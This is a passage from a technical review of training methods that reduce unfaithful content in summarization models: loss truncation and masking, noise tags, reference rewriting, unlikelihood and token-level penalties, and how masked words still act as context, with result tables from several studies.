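Entity-based truncation did better than standard truncation on Cochrane and ASSET and worse on the other three datasets. The gain on Cochrane was large, but ROUGE-L fell from 44.7 to 21.8 and the QuestEval score from 0.546 to 0.446, so the model may have avoided errors mainly by leaving things out. On XSum, both cleaning rules did slightly better than either kind of truncation. The two rules produce almost the same XSum training set, since each reference is one sentence, but their results differ by 0.7 points.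 Differences of about a point are therefore probably noise.

The entity matcher is also strict. It flagged 74 of 100 CNN/DailyMail references, about three times the share in which Hasan and colleagues' raters found unsupported information. Because the same kind of matching cleaned the data and scored the output, the results for the two cleaning rules have the circularity problem described earlier.

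The assumption can fail in both directions. Supported text can have a high loss because the article offers many good ways to continue. If it names six people, each may be a reasonable next word, and the model divides the probability among them. A rare surname can be hard to predict even when it appears in the article, though this is less of a problem because models learn to copy early in training. Cao, Dong and colleagues raise the case of a summary that requires arithmetic on figures in the article. A reference that correctly adds up the victims of two accidents is faithful, but a model that can't add will assign the total a high loss.

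Unsupported text can have a low loss when it follows a convention or states a familiar fact. Many Cochrane summaries state that "the evidence is current to" some date, even when the abstract gives none. The date may be hard to guess, but the phrase before it is easy, and fine-tuned models learned to write the phrase and then made up a date. In the MUFASSA example, the summarizer gave "Kezia" a probability of 0.924, a loss of only 0.08, although the article didn't supply the name. Larger models store more such facts, so loss may become a worse guide to what the source supports as models improve.

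In *Error Norm Truncation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the reasons for a high loss by using all the predicted probabilities, not just the one for the reference's word. Their score is the Euclidean distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction, which would put 1 on the reference's word and 0 on everything else. If that word has a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99 is spread evenly over 99 alternatives, the score is about 0.995. If the 0.99 is all on one alternative, the score is 1.40. The method drops words with high scores, where the model gave most of the probability to a different word.

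On the 300 Gigaword headlines with the exact unsupported words marked, this score separated supported from unsupported words more clearly than the loss did. It may still miss many XSum errors. If the model predicts a first name but spreads its probability over dozens of names, "John" gets a low score. The method would catch "John" only if the model gave a high probability to something else, such as "Smith". In summarization, Li, Xu and colleagues tested the method only on CNN/DailyMail and did not measure faithfulness. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.2 to 42.6 for a small T5 model and stayed at 43.5 for BART.

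### Whether the warm-up does lasting damage

Truncation can't begin until the model's losses help identify errors, so the model first trains on everything, including the errors. This warm-up took half of the training in both the headline experiment and the word-level XSum experiment. Skipping a word afterwards doesn't train the model to avoid it, so a model that learned to add first names during the warm-up could keep adding them.

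In the word-level experiment, errors fell after step 5,000, which suggests that some of the damage is reversible. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) provide more evidence in *CaPE*, although they chose clean examples with detectors instead of the loss. They took a BART model trained on all of XSum and trained it further on references with few errors according to the arc model. The share of summaries without any flagged error rose from 34.8 to 41.4 percent, so most still contained at least one. ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.3 to 44.8.

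Training without the warm-up also has drawbacks. When Choubey and colleagues trained BART only on the quarter of XSum that passed an entity filter, ROUGE-1 was 41.7, compared with 45.7 for training on everything, and the summaries included fewer of the references' entities. In their full method, which combines the weights of models trained on clean and noisy examples, starting from the model trained on all the data gave similar entity matching and better scores on ROUGE and the arc model's checks than starting without the warm-up. On this evidence, the warm-up does more good than harm, but it leaves errors that truncation alone probably won't remove.

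A shorter warm-up might keep most of the benefit. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about both facts it already knew and new ones. It learned the format of the task within one or two passes through the data. Then, as it absorbed the new facts, its accuracy on known facts held out from training fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93 percent. When the training data contained no new facts, accuracy stayed stable. The experiment measured what the model remembered, not whether it stuck to a source, but the order is the same as on XSum, where models learn the task first and the unsupported details later.

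### Loss-based selection since 2025

Recent work on fine-tuning general language models uses the same idea, mostly for other purposes. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) leaves the hardest tokens out of the loss so that the model keeps more of its other skills. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) stops training the model to imitate the text at tokens where the model is very uncertain or has already moved far from its original predictions.

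Other methods change the loss so that hard words count for less. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied several such losses, including one that replaces −log p with −p and needs no cutoff or detector. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes this version as recently popularized. Under log loss, "John" and "43" in the Leeds reference supply about 45 percent of the total push on the model. The new loss multiplies the push at each word by p, which is close to zero for very improbable words, so the two words' share would drop below 1 percent.

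Li, Qiu and colleagues found that losses of this kind did better than log loss when the model was already strong at the task and worse when it was weak. In between, neither was consistently better. A weak model gives a low probability to nearly everything, including what it most needs to learn, which is also why truncation needs a warm-up.

Some methods remove the easy words instead. *Token Cleaning* (2025) treats common phrases and patterns as noise because the model learned them in pretraining. In a noisy summary dataset, removing them could raise the share of unsupported words among those the model still trains on.

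Comparing two models' losses may be more promising. *ssToken* (2025) describes earlier methods that first train a reference model on high-quality data, then score each token by how much higher its loss is under the model being trained than under the reference model. An unsupported first name would be hard for both models to predict, so its excess loss would be small and the method would tend to skip it. The method would keep a supported name that the reference model can predict. This would address one of the main weaknesses of plain truncation, but it requires a clean dataset, and it would not distinguish an invented but conventional detail from any other word that both models predict easily.

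## The case for rewriting, labelling or penalising unsupported content

Some researchers argue that masking and filtering waste information, because knowledge of what is unsupported could be used to train the model. When a detector flags "43" in the Leeds reference, for example, the flag shows that the article gives no age. Masking only skips the word, so the model learns nothing about whether an age belongs there, and filtering drops the whole reference. These researchers have instead tried labelling each reference by how noisy it is, correcting the reference, and training the model to avoid the unsupported words.

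### A noise tag for each example

In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) kept every training pair and put a tag in front of each source to show how much unsupported content its reference contained. She scored the references for noise and divided them into five groups, each with its own tag. The model learns what kind of output goes with each tag. At generation time, every source gets the tag for the least noisy group.

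She tried two ways of scoring noise. The first is the share of the reference's words that do not appear in the source. If the Leeds article contains all nine supported words, its reference scores 2/11, or 0.18. The second uses two models, only one of which is given the source. A word counts as noise if the model with the source fails to predict it and the model without the source gives it a higher probability. This method tolerates paraphrase better, because a reworded but supported phrase can still be easy to predict from the source.

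The test data came from WikiBio, which is a table-to-text dataset, not a summarization one. It pairs a table of facts about a person with a reference sentence from their biography, and about 62 percent of the references contain information that isn't in the table. Three people rated each output for 200 tables, accepting as supported anything a non-expert could infer from the table.

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
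|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

Filippova also trained a model on only the cleanest fifth of the data. It scored 76.3 on an automatic measure of how much of the output the table supports, compared with 75.9 for ordinary training and 79.5 and 78.5 for the tagged models. It also left out more of the table's content. These results favor tags over filtering, but the filter was severe, and the small network had no pretraining, so it needed more data than a model like BART would.

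Tagging a reference as noisy keeps "43" as a target, and the model learns to associate unsupported ages with the noisy tag. It has to learn what to write instead from examples tagged as clean. As with filtering, few of those examples will show how to summarize an article that gives only a surname.

The markers that Aharoni and colleagues tested on news summaries work the same way, and whether they outperformed filtering depended on how the researchers chose checkpoints. A single tag also can't show which words are unsupported. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) labels individual words instead, and other researchers have flagged single tokens in pretraining.

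### Rewriting the reference

Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, corrected the references themselves. Their program searches the source for every name, number and date in the reference. They tried three rules for the ones it can't find:

- Replace the entity with a shorter version from the source. "Mikel Arteta" became "Arteta", just as "John Smith" would become "Smith". If the source has no shorter version, the entity stays.
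- Remove the entity, along with grammatically related words such as a preposition that would be left hanging.
- Combine the two, replacing where possible and removing the rest.

If the program also tidies the commas, the combined rule turns the Leeds reference into "Smith has been jailed for robbing a Leeds shop". With "43" gone, the model learns to write "has" directly after "Smith". Filtering and masking can't teach this, because neither creates new examples of summaries that omit details missing from the article. Removal changed 75 percent of XSum's training references, and replacement changed 26 percent.

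The full system also uses, in pretraining, sentences that the rest of the document supports, and it adds a placeholder to each source so that fine-tuning resembles pretraining. Finally, it uses contrastive training, in which a program makes false copies of the corrected reference by swapping entities, such as replacing Leeds with another town. The model learns to represent the article as more similar to the corrected reference than to the false copies.

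Wan and Bansal tested the parts separately on XSum, starting from their own pretrained model. The arc model counted the errors.

| Fine-tuning on XSum | Words with errors | Sentences with errors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.3% | 59.3% | 33.0 |
| Replace | 10.6% | 55.1% | 32.5 |
| Remove | 6.4% | 39.9% | 30.4 |
| Combined | 6.1% | 39.0% | 31.2 |
| Contrastive training only | 11.5% | 57.6% | 32.1 |
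| Combined plus contrastive training | 6.1% | 38.9% | 31.2 |
| Full system | 6.1% | 38.7% | 31.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from rewriting the references. Contrastive training helped a little on its own and added almost nothing once the references were correct. The arc model was not used to choose what to rewrite, so these scores are not circular.

Three crowd workers also judged the summaries of 100 articles. They found 39.7 percent of the full system's summaries factual, compared with 27.3 percent for an ordinary PEGASUS model and 32.0 percent for BART with arc-based masking. The lead over masking was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the two systems had different pretraining. The pretraining probably explains little of the lead, because an ordinary PEGASUS model with the same fine-tuning made almost as few errors as the full system.

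Rewriting references by rule can break sentences. One reference said that Great Britain's Becky James had won her second Olympic silver in Rio. After her name was removed, the sentence began with "Won her second Olympic silver" and had no subject. Wan and Bansal also found broken sentences when the program removed the object of a verb. A summarizer trained on enough of these references could learn to write fragments. A model trained to correct references might make smoother edits, and Adams and colleagues did this with hospital references.

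The program can also remove information the reader needs. In a set of how-to articles, advice to call 911 became "Call if you think you are in danger". Entity rewriting barely changed faithfulness on that dataset, where 46.8 percent of the generated sentences had errors before rewriting and 46.9 percent had errors after.

Even a few uncorrected references can do harm. When Wan and Bansal fine-tuned their model on small samples of XSum without correcting the references, errors began to rise with 10 examples. When they corrected the references and added contrastive training, the share of sentences with errors fell from 38.9 percent with no examples to 33.0 percent with 1,000.

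### Training against unsupported words

Rewriting removes "43" from the data but doesn't teach the model that writing "43" would be a mistake. Huang and colleagues tried to teach this using the model-written summaries in which GPT-4o had marked unfaithful spans. They trained every model on the clean summaries with the ordinary loss, weighted by 1 − ε, and compared three ways to use the unfaithful summaries, with weight ε.

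Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the marked words:

L = ε Σ log p(yᵢ | source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Unlikelihood training rewards the model for giving probability to anything except the marked word:

L = −ε Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

Both lower the probability of "43", but in opposite circumstances. The table shows the push on the word's score before weighting, measured the same way as for the ordinary loss.

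| Probability of "43" | Ordinary training | Masking | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | up 0.998 | 0 | down 0.998 | down 0.002 |
| 0.5 | up 0.5 | 0 | down 0.5 | down 0.5 |
| 0.9 | up 0.1 | 0 | down 0.1 | down 0.9 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on words that are already very improbable, and it keeps pushing however improbable they become. This probably explains why it helped only when its weight, ε, was about 0.01. Larger weights made the models worse and eventually left them unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training pushes less as a word becomes improbable, and it still helped with ε at 0.7.

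The third method, task vector negation, works on the model's weights. Fine-tuning one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones changes the weights by τ₊ and τ₋. The final weights are

θ = θ₀ + (1 − ε)τ₊ − ετ₋

where θ₀ stands for the original weights. No part of this formula refers to the position of "43". It subtracts whatever the second copy learned, including how to write the supported words around the errors. Choubey and colleagues had used a similar formula in 2021 with collected references. They added the difference between a model fine-tuned on clean references and one fine-tuned on noisy references to a model trained on everything.

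These are the faithfulness scores that GPT-4o gave to summaries of XSum articles, on a five-point scale, with ε at 0.01, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three methods in turn:

| Model | Clean summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.88 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 3.74 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 3.99 | 4.03 | 4.24 | 4.09 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 4.55 |
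| Llama, 8 billion | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |

Unlikelihood training did best for every model, except on dialogues, where task vector negation was slightly better for the two larger models. AlignScore also rose for all four models with unlikelihood training.

These results may not carry over to references written by journalists. The marked words came from language models that nearly always chose their most probable word, so a model in training is likely to assign many of them high probability too, and unlikelihood training penalises probable words heavily. An unsupported age in a journalist's reference, such as "43", is one of dozens of plausible ages, so the model would probably assign it a lower probability and the penalty would have less effect.

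In the earlier example of 100 articles that give only a surname, 90 references open with a first name, and masking with an imperfect detector leaves a model that does so 59 percent of the time. Adding an unlikelihood penalty to each flagged name, with the same weight as an ordinary target, would cut that rate to about 15 percent if all 90 references used the same name. If the references were spread evenly over 50 names, the rate would fall only to 58 percent, because each name would have too little probability for the penalty to have much effect. Likewise, a penalty on "43" discourages that number but does little to teach the model to leave the age out.

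Preference training works on whole summaries and needs no detector. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on half the data. For the other half, they made corrupted summaries by drawing some words from a model that wasn't given the source, then trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the references. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, AlignScore on XSum rose from 56.3 to 65.1, while ROUGE-L fell from 34.9 to 27.6. GPT-4 rated the new summaries more faithful than those from ordinary fine-tuning in 61 percent of comparisons, and less faithful in 36 percent. But the reference is always the preferred answer, so an unsupported detail such as "43" still counts as correct. Faithfulness presumably improved because the corrupted summaries were even less faithful than the references.

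### Credit for single words

Three methods from 2026 judge words one at a time, but only TOPL, by Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, was tested mainly on summarization. TOPL trains a model to classify tokens. The model reads the source and the summary up to and including the unsupported "43", and a small classifier attached partway through the network estimates the probability that "43" is correct. Training lowers that estimate but does not train the model to produce particular words. Afterward, the researchers discard the classifier, keep the changes to the network, and use the model to write summaries.

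The training data were model-written summaries with artificial errors. The test covered 11 other summarization datasets, and an entailment model from the MiniCheck family scored each sentence from 0 to 1.

| Training | Qwen3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| One correct-or-corrupted label per summary | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
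| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |

TOPL beat ordinary fine-tuning for all three models, by 0.006 to 0.022. It also beat the version with one label per summary, so word-level detail seems to matter. On held-out summaries from the training dataset, however, TOPL did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with Gemma. Unlikelihood training made Qwen3 worse here, although it had helped every model in the earlier study. One possible reason is that these errors were artificial, so the models may have assigned them low probability from the start. In a separate machine translation test, TOPL again scored highest.

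The researchers argue that learning to classify words improves writing because it teaches the network to separate correct from corrupted tokens internally, and this separation then steers what the network writes. When they used the trained weights to tell the two kinds of token apart, TOPL's weights scored 0.75 on average and those from ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.63, where chance is 0.5.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, so the model learns from its own answers instead of references. A larger model checks each factual claim and gives a credit of −1 to each token that makes a claim wrong. The supported factual tokens split a positive credit equal in size to the negative total, and the rest get zero. If a model wrote the Leeds reference itself, "John" and "43" would each get −1, and the other nine words would each get 2/9, or about 0.22, if they all belonged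 to supported claims. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

The tests covered question answering and RAGTruth, which combines news summaries and other tasks in a single score. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of RAGTruth responses without errors rose from 40.4 to 98.4 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for the best method that gave each whole response a single reward. With penalties but no positive credit, the share was only 86.0 percent, so penalties alone were less effective even at preventing errors. On financial questions, a combined score for faithfulness and informativeness fell from 53.6 to 38.6 when the penalty covered a whole claim, such as "John Smith, 43", instead of only the part that was wrong.

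The model that labels the claims in training also seems to provide the faithfulness scores. When a separate judge compared BALTO with the other reinforcement learning methods, those methods won fewer than half of the comparisons in 11 of 12 tests.

PRISM, by Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), adds a small unlikelihood penalty to ordinary training on factual spans that may be unsupported. The penalty moves some of the reference word's probability to the alternatives, in proportion to their current probabilities. It applies only if the reference word is already the model's top prediction and would remain so after the move. In the Leeds example, "43" has a probability of only 0.002, so the model learns it in the ordinary way, without a penalty, at least until it becomes the top prediction.

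The second condition has the odd effect of exempting the words most likely to be unsupported, because the penalty in the published formula never applies at the maximum risk score of 1. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.9 and the next most probable word has 0.05. The penalty applies if the first word's risk score is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8, because the larger shift in probability would make another word the first choice.

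Xu and colleagues trained on chat responses and tested question answering, general skills and whether the given context supports the output, but they did not test on a summarization dataset. The average factual score rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for the smallest model, from 73.0 to 75.7 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1. For the smallest model, a variant that masked risky facts without moving any probability scored 73.8. This is one of the few comparisons of masking with a penalty, but the differences are too small to show clearly which works better.

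### What wrong labels cost

Wrong labels do more harm with penalties than with masking. If a detector wrongly flags "Smith", masking removes one good target, and the model can still learn from other examples that surnames belong there, whereas a penalty trains it to avoid the correct surname.

Suppose a supported word is always the right choice in some context, and the detector wrongly flags it 24 percent of the time, which is the arc model's error rate on supported words. With masking, every remaining target is that word, so its probability can still rise to 1. With an unlikelihood penalty of equal weight, the loss is lowest when the word's probability is 0.76, so the model would avoid the correct word about a quarter of the time.

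Missed errors have the opposite effect. Suppose every reference in some context contains the same unsupported word, and the detector catches it 75 percent of the time. Masking leaves only the missed cases as targets, and they all train the model to write the word. With the penalty, the word's probability settles at 0.25. The objection is therefore right about false alarms, but a penalty can compensate for missed errors where masking can't, at least when the error is predictable.

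Li, Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of labeling mistake by corrupting BALTO's labels on the financial questions. When they left a fifth of the unsupported tokens unlabeled, the combined score fell from 53.6 to 48.7. When they labeled a fifth of the supported tokens as unsupported, it fell to 33.2, slightly below the model's score of 34.6 before training.

However, the second test changed far more labels. Only about 3 percent of the tokens in these answers were unsupported. An answer of 1,000 tokens would have about 28 of them, so missing a fifth would remove five or six penalties. If 400 tokens belonged to supported claims, mislabeling a fifth of those would add 80 wrong penalties to the 28 right ones. The experiment shows that a model performs much worse when most penalties fall on correct text, but it doesn't show the effect of a few wrong penalties.

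Real detectors fall in between. On 90 human-labelled examples, 81 percent of the claims that BALTO's checker rejected were unsupported. With the arc model's flags, over 40 percent of penalties would fall on supported words. Huang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels, but the rise in AlignScore suggests that the labels were accurate enough to help.

A gain over the starting model is weak evidence that the labels were right. When Huang, Carvalho and colleagues assigned TOPL's labels at random, the scores of Llama and Gemma dropped sharply, but Qwen3 still scored higher than it had before training.

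Mistakes in tagging and rewriting do less harm. A wrong noise tag moves a good reference into a noisier group, where the model can still learn from its wording. A wrong deletion during rewriting teaches the model to leave out a fact, as with the missing 911, which makes the summary less useful but usually not unfaithful. Because the arc model is so imprecise, rewriting is probably the safer way to use its flags on names and numbers.

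## Whether a masked word still affects training as context

Like loss masking, loss truncation and unlikelihood penalties change how an unsupported word is used as a target, but not how it is used as context for later words. This follows from the loss formula. It is far less certain how much keeping the word as context harms a summarizer.

### What the mask leaves in place

Suppose a detector flags word k of a reference and the mask gives it a weight of zero. The loss is then

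L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), summed over every i except k

In every term after position k, the list y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ still contains yₖ.

The gradients, the signals that adjust the model's weights, show the same thing. Write hₖ for the numbers that the decoder computes when it reads yₖ, and ℓᵢ for the loss on word i. Then

∂L/∂hₖ = Σ ∂ℓᵢ/∂hₖ, summed over every i after k

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, study a model that reads a larger model's reasoning but trains only on the final answer. They point out that masking removes a word's own loss, but later words attend to its internal state, so their losses can still send gradients through it. The formula supports the stronger claim that, with a summed loss and the same weights, masking yₖ doesn't change the gradient through hₖ, the model's state after reading the word. A decoder predicts yₖ before reading it, so the loss on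 yₖ never passes through hₖ, even without the mask.

In the Leeds reference, "John" is the first word, so all nine words that masking keeps come after it, and eight of them also come after "43". All of the remaining loss of 2.9 therefore comes from predictions made with an unsupported word in the context. The model still learns to write "Smith" after "John", and "has been jailed" after "John Smith, 43,". If masking works, the model won't write "John" when it summarizes a new article, so the example trains it to continue an opening that it should never produce. Nothing in the example trains it to open with "Smith".

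The effect of masked words on training depends on how much of this practice carries over to summaries without them. Real networks fall somewhere between a lookup table of beginnings, which would learn nothing about "Smith has been" from "John Smith, 43, has been", and a model that ignores earlier words, for which all of the practice would carry over. The amount probably differs from word to word. "Leeds" depends mostly on the article and the two or three words before it, so the model can learn it about equally well with or without a first name at the start. "Smith" is more of a problem because "John" signals that a surname comes next, which makes "Smith" easier to predict than it would be at the start of a summary.

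Singh and colleagues provide some evidence that text outside the loss can change a model substantially. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rank tables by how well they answer a question. In two versions, they computed the loss only on the correct ranking, but one version also had a larger model's reasoning in its context. That version scored an average of 5.5 points higher, out of 100, on four benchmarks absent from the training data.

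The extra context helped in that case, but it also made the answer easy to find because the reasoning usually ended by stating the ranking. In a related task, judging whether a passage was relevant, the training loss fell about tenfold at the start of the second pass through the data, while the held-out loss barely moved. Singh and colleagues think the model was memorizing answers. Predicting "Smith" after "John" is a small example of the same problem, because the prediction looks well learned partly due to a word the model won't have later.

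Unsupported words may also be useful as context. No mask is perfect, and a model that writes "John" by mistake needs to know how to return to what the article supports. Corrupting a model's input while keeping its targets clean is an old way to make models more robust. *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (2025) reports that hiding randomly chosen input words during training reduced hallucinations on three summarization datasets, including XSum. However, the evaluation covered only 100 summaries per dataset, and the language models that judged them used the reference summaries for comparison, which in XSum are often unfaithful themselves. The hidden words were also chosen at random, rather than because the article didn't support them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that unsupported context always does harm.

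### How the problem differs between architectures

BART, PEGASUS and most current language models generate text from left to right, so an unsupported word can affect only what comes after it. If the Leeds reference had instead ended with an unsupported "while on bail", those words would have had almost no effect as context once masked, because only the full stop and the end marker would follow them. News introductions often put a person's full name and age near the start, where unsupported details can affect the most later words.

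In the entity-chain model of Narayan and colleagues, one decoder writes a list of entities and then the summary, and it trains on both as a single target. For the Leeds reference, the list would be "John Smith | 43 | Leeds". If the mask covers "John" and "43" only in the summary, the model still learns to predict them in the list. Masking them in the summary would also remove very little loss, because the model can already copy them from the list. The mask has to cover the list as well, and even then the masked entries remain in the context for every word of the summary.

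This problem is worse in longer summaries. Narayan and colleagues got better results on CNN/DailyMail when they listed the entities of all the sentences first than when they put a separate list before each sentence. When all the entities come first, an unsupported name from the last sentence becomes context for the first sentence.

All of this is inference from the design, since nobody seems to have trained an entity-chain model with a loss mask. The design does allow a remedy that ordinary decoders lack. Its drop-prompt mechanism deletes unsupported entries from the list, so they no longer serve as context for the summary. The model can still add unsupported details that are typical of the genre, though. In the Walsall example, deleting the invented first name and the "two" of a two-year deal removed both from the summary, but the model trained on all the data now wrote that Leahy had joined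 "on a free transfer", which the reference doesn't mention.

Masked diffusion models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. In training, they learn to restore words that a program has blanked out. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) uses one to correct outdated summaries. The model fills each blank using the source and the summary words on both sides. In a model like this, a visible "43" is context for "Smith" as well as for "jailed", so an error at the end of a reference can affect every word before it.

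*Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) proposes a way to correct errors that diffusion models make while generating text. The model treats a wrong word the same as a right one and uses it as context for predicting the rest. The fix is to mask the suspect word again and fill it in later, when more of the text is in place, although the new word may also be wrong.

The same idea could work for noisy references. A training program could keep "John" and "43" blank in every pass and leave them out of the loss, so the model would neither predict them nor use them as context. Blanks are a normal input for a diffusion model, but not for an ordinary decoder. However, a blank still takes up a position, and the unselected words stay fixed in Zou and colleagues' method, so a blank between two commas after a man's name suggests an age.

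### When masked words turn into padding

A common programming mistake can remove masked words from the context. During training, an encoder-decoder model such as BART uses the reference both as the labels to predict and, shifted one place to the right, as the decoder's input. Many programs supply only the labels and let the software library build the decoder's input from them. To mask a word, they replace its label with −100, which makes the loss function skip it. If the library builds the input from the masked labels, it turns each −100 into a padding token, and the decoder receives padding in place of the word.

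*The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) describes this fault in Hugging Face's widely used training software. The team was fine-tuning Whisper, a speech recognizer, and masked the fixed tokens that open every transcript. Whisper uses its end marker as padding, so the decoder received a start marker followed by a row of end markers. The fault showed up as a loss of about 10.7, roughly what a model would get by guessing evenly across its vocabulary. Passing the decoder's input explicitly fixes the problem.

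In a summarizer the symptom would probably be much milder. Two padding tokens among eleven words might barely change the loss, so the fault could go unnoticed. The decoder would also no longer read "John", so a researcher who believed they were testing only loss masking would be testing it together with a crude way of hiding the word.

Singh and colleagues also warn that the mask has to line up with the one-place shift between inputs and labels. If the mask in the Leeds example is one place late, training drops "Smith" and keeps "John".

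### Corrupting one role at a time

The best evidence that the two roles behave differently comes from pretraining, in which a model learns from general text. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, wrote the loss with one stream of text for context, c, and another for targets, y:

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary training, the two streams are the same. The researchers replaced about a tenth of the tokens in the training text and chose which stream received the replacements.

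| Condition | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original text | Original text |
| Target-only noise | Original text | Text with replacements |
| Context-only noise | Text with replacements | Original text |
| Standard noise | Text with replacements | Text with replacements |

They used two kinds of replacement. A random replacement could be any token in the vocabulary. For a predictable one, a small language model ranked the possible next tokens based on the preceding text, and a program drew a whole word from those ranked 10th to 50th. The highest-ranked tokens often include the original word or a close variant, while these lower-ranked ones tend to fit the preceding text but still be wrong. Neither method used the text that followed. A cleanly trained model had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and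 17.4 on the random ones.

In the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text. They measured damage as the increase in loss on clean, unseen text compared with clean training. Predictable and random replacements did similar damage when they appeared in both the context and the targets. When they appeared only in the targets, predictable replacements did less damage than random ones, as their lower loss would suggest, but they did more damage when they appeared only in the context.

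Predictable replacements did more damage as context than as targets throughout training. The model with corrupted context did worse than the model with corrupted targets on 95.1 percent of 19,531 stretches of unseen text. With random replacements, the model with corrupted context did better 99.6 percent of the time.

The pattern held for SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and for already pretrained Qwen3 models. At a 10 percent replacement rate, the gap between the two kinds was 0.06 to 0.09 in the target role and 0.04 to 0.07 in the context role. At 3 percent, the gaps shrank to 0.03 and 0.01 but kept the same direction. The researchers also repeated two settings with three random seeds each and found the reversal every time.

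A likely reason is that a random token is obviously out of place, so a model can learn to disregard it, while a plausible wrong word is harder to detect. The researchers tested part of this by varying how well a replacement fitted the text before it and, separately, the next 16 tokens. When the replacement was used as a target, a better fit with the earlier text always reduced the damage. When it was used as context, a better fit with the earlier text reduced the damage slightly if the replacement also fitted the tokens that followed, and increased it otherwise.

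Longer passages gave a similar result. A language model wrote 32 tokens to continue a human text, after which the original text resumed. The machine-written passages were easy to predict, but they raised the loss on the first human token after them by 8.7 to 9.6, compared with 6.4 for random tokens. In training, these passages did less damage than random tokens as targets but more as context. When they served as both, they did less damage overall despite being worse context (0.018 for the most predictable kind, against 0.025 for random tokens in the same set of runs).

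### Masking known errors and marking them

Yuan and colleagues then gave the training program the exact positions of the predictable replacements, as though it had a perfect detector, and compared two ways of using them. The first was an ordinary loss mask. The second was a reliability flag, which kept every word and every loss but added a learned marker to each wrong word in the model's input:

input for word i = embedding of the word + 0.5 × (marker for reliable or unreliable)

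The model predicts each word before it receives that word's marker, so the marker can affect only later predictions. In testing, every word carried the "reliable" marker.

The measure was the share of the damage recovered. Zero percent means the model was no better than one trained normally on the corrupted text, and 100 percent means it was as good as one trained on clean text.

| Use of the known positions | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
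|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | −13% | −0.3% |
| Reliability flag | 39% | 41% |

Masking recovered nothing, and it made GPT-2 worse. The masked GPT-2 model beat the unmasked one on only 17 percent of the held-out stretches, while the flag improved the loss on 97 percent of them. Placing the same number of flags at random positions recovered −1 percent. The flags therefore helped because they showed which words were wrong, and masking the loss on those same words did not provide this benefit.

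The experiment doesn't rule out that loss masking can work. Masking removed about a tenth of the targets and supplied no correct words in their place. Some of the masked targets may have been worth learning from, since a word that a language model ranks 20th is wrong but often of the right type. The test also covered only predictable replacements, which do less harm as targets. Masking might help with random replacements, which do more of their damage as targets.

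### How far the result carries over to summaries

Yuan and colleagues did not train summarizers. They used artificial errors, gave their models no source document, and measured loss on clean text rather than faithfulness. A summarizer always receives the article as input, which should make it rely less on its own earlier words.

The most important difference is in what follows the error. A program replaced a word without changing the rest of the sentence, so the continuation fitted the new word only by chance. In a reference, one person normally wrote the whole sentence, so the continuation fits the error. "Smith" follows naturally from "John", and the reporter who wrote "43" knew that the rest of the sentence was about the same man. In such cases, a better fit with the earlier text slightly reduced the damage as context, so the reversal may be weak or absent in XSum.

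An unsupported word in a reference is also usually true, so it gives the model accurate information about the words that follow. The model won't have that information when it writes its own summaries. Suppose an article names only Smith and uses no pronouns, and the reference reads "Smith, a mother of two, has lost her appeal". A mask covers "a mother of two", which the article doesn't mention. The word "her" stays in the loss, and the masked phrase makes it easy to predict. When the model summarizes a similar article without first writing such a phrase, it has to guess between "his" and "her". A strict detector would flag "her" too, but the word is easy to miss.

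Held-out loss might not reveal this problem. XSum's test references contain unsupported first names and ages, as its training references do, so a model that has learned to expect them will score well.

Some summary data may resemble the conditions of the pretraining experiment more closely. When a clinician corrects one fact in an AI-drafted note using knowledge from outside the record, the sentences after it may still fit the old fact. The new fact is then unsupported by the record and inconsistent with what follows. Nobody seems to have tested whether the context effect is stronger in such notes.

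### Hiding flagged words in translation

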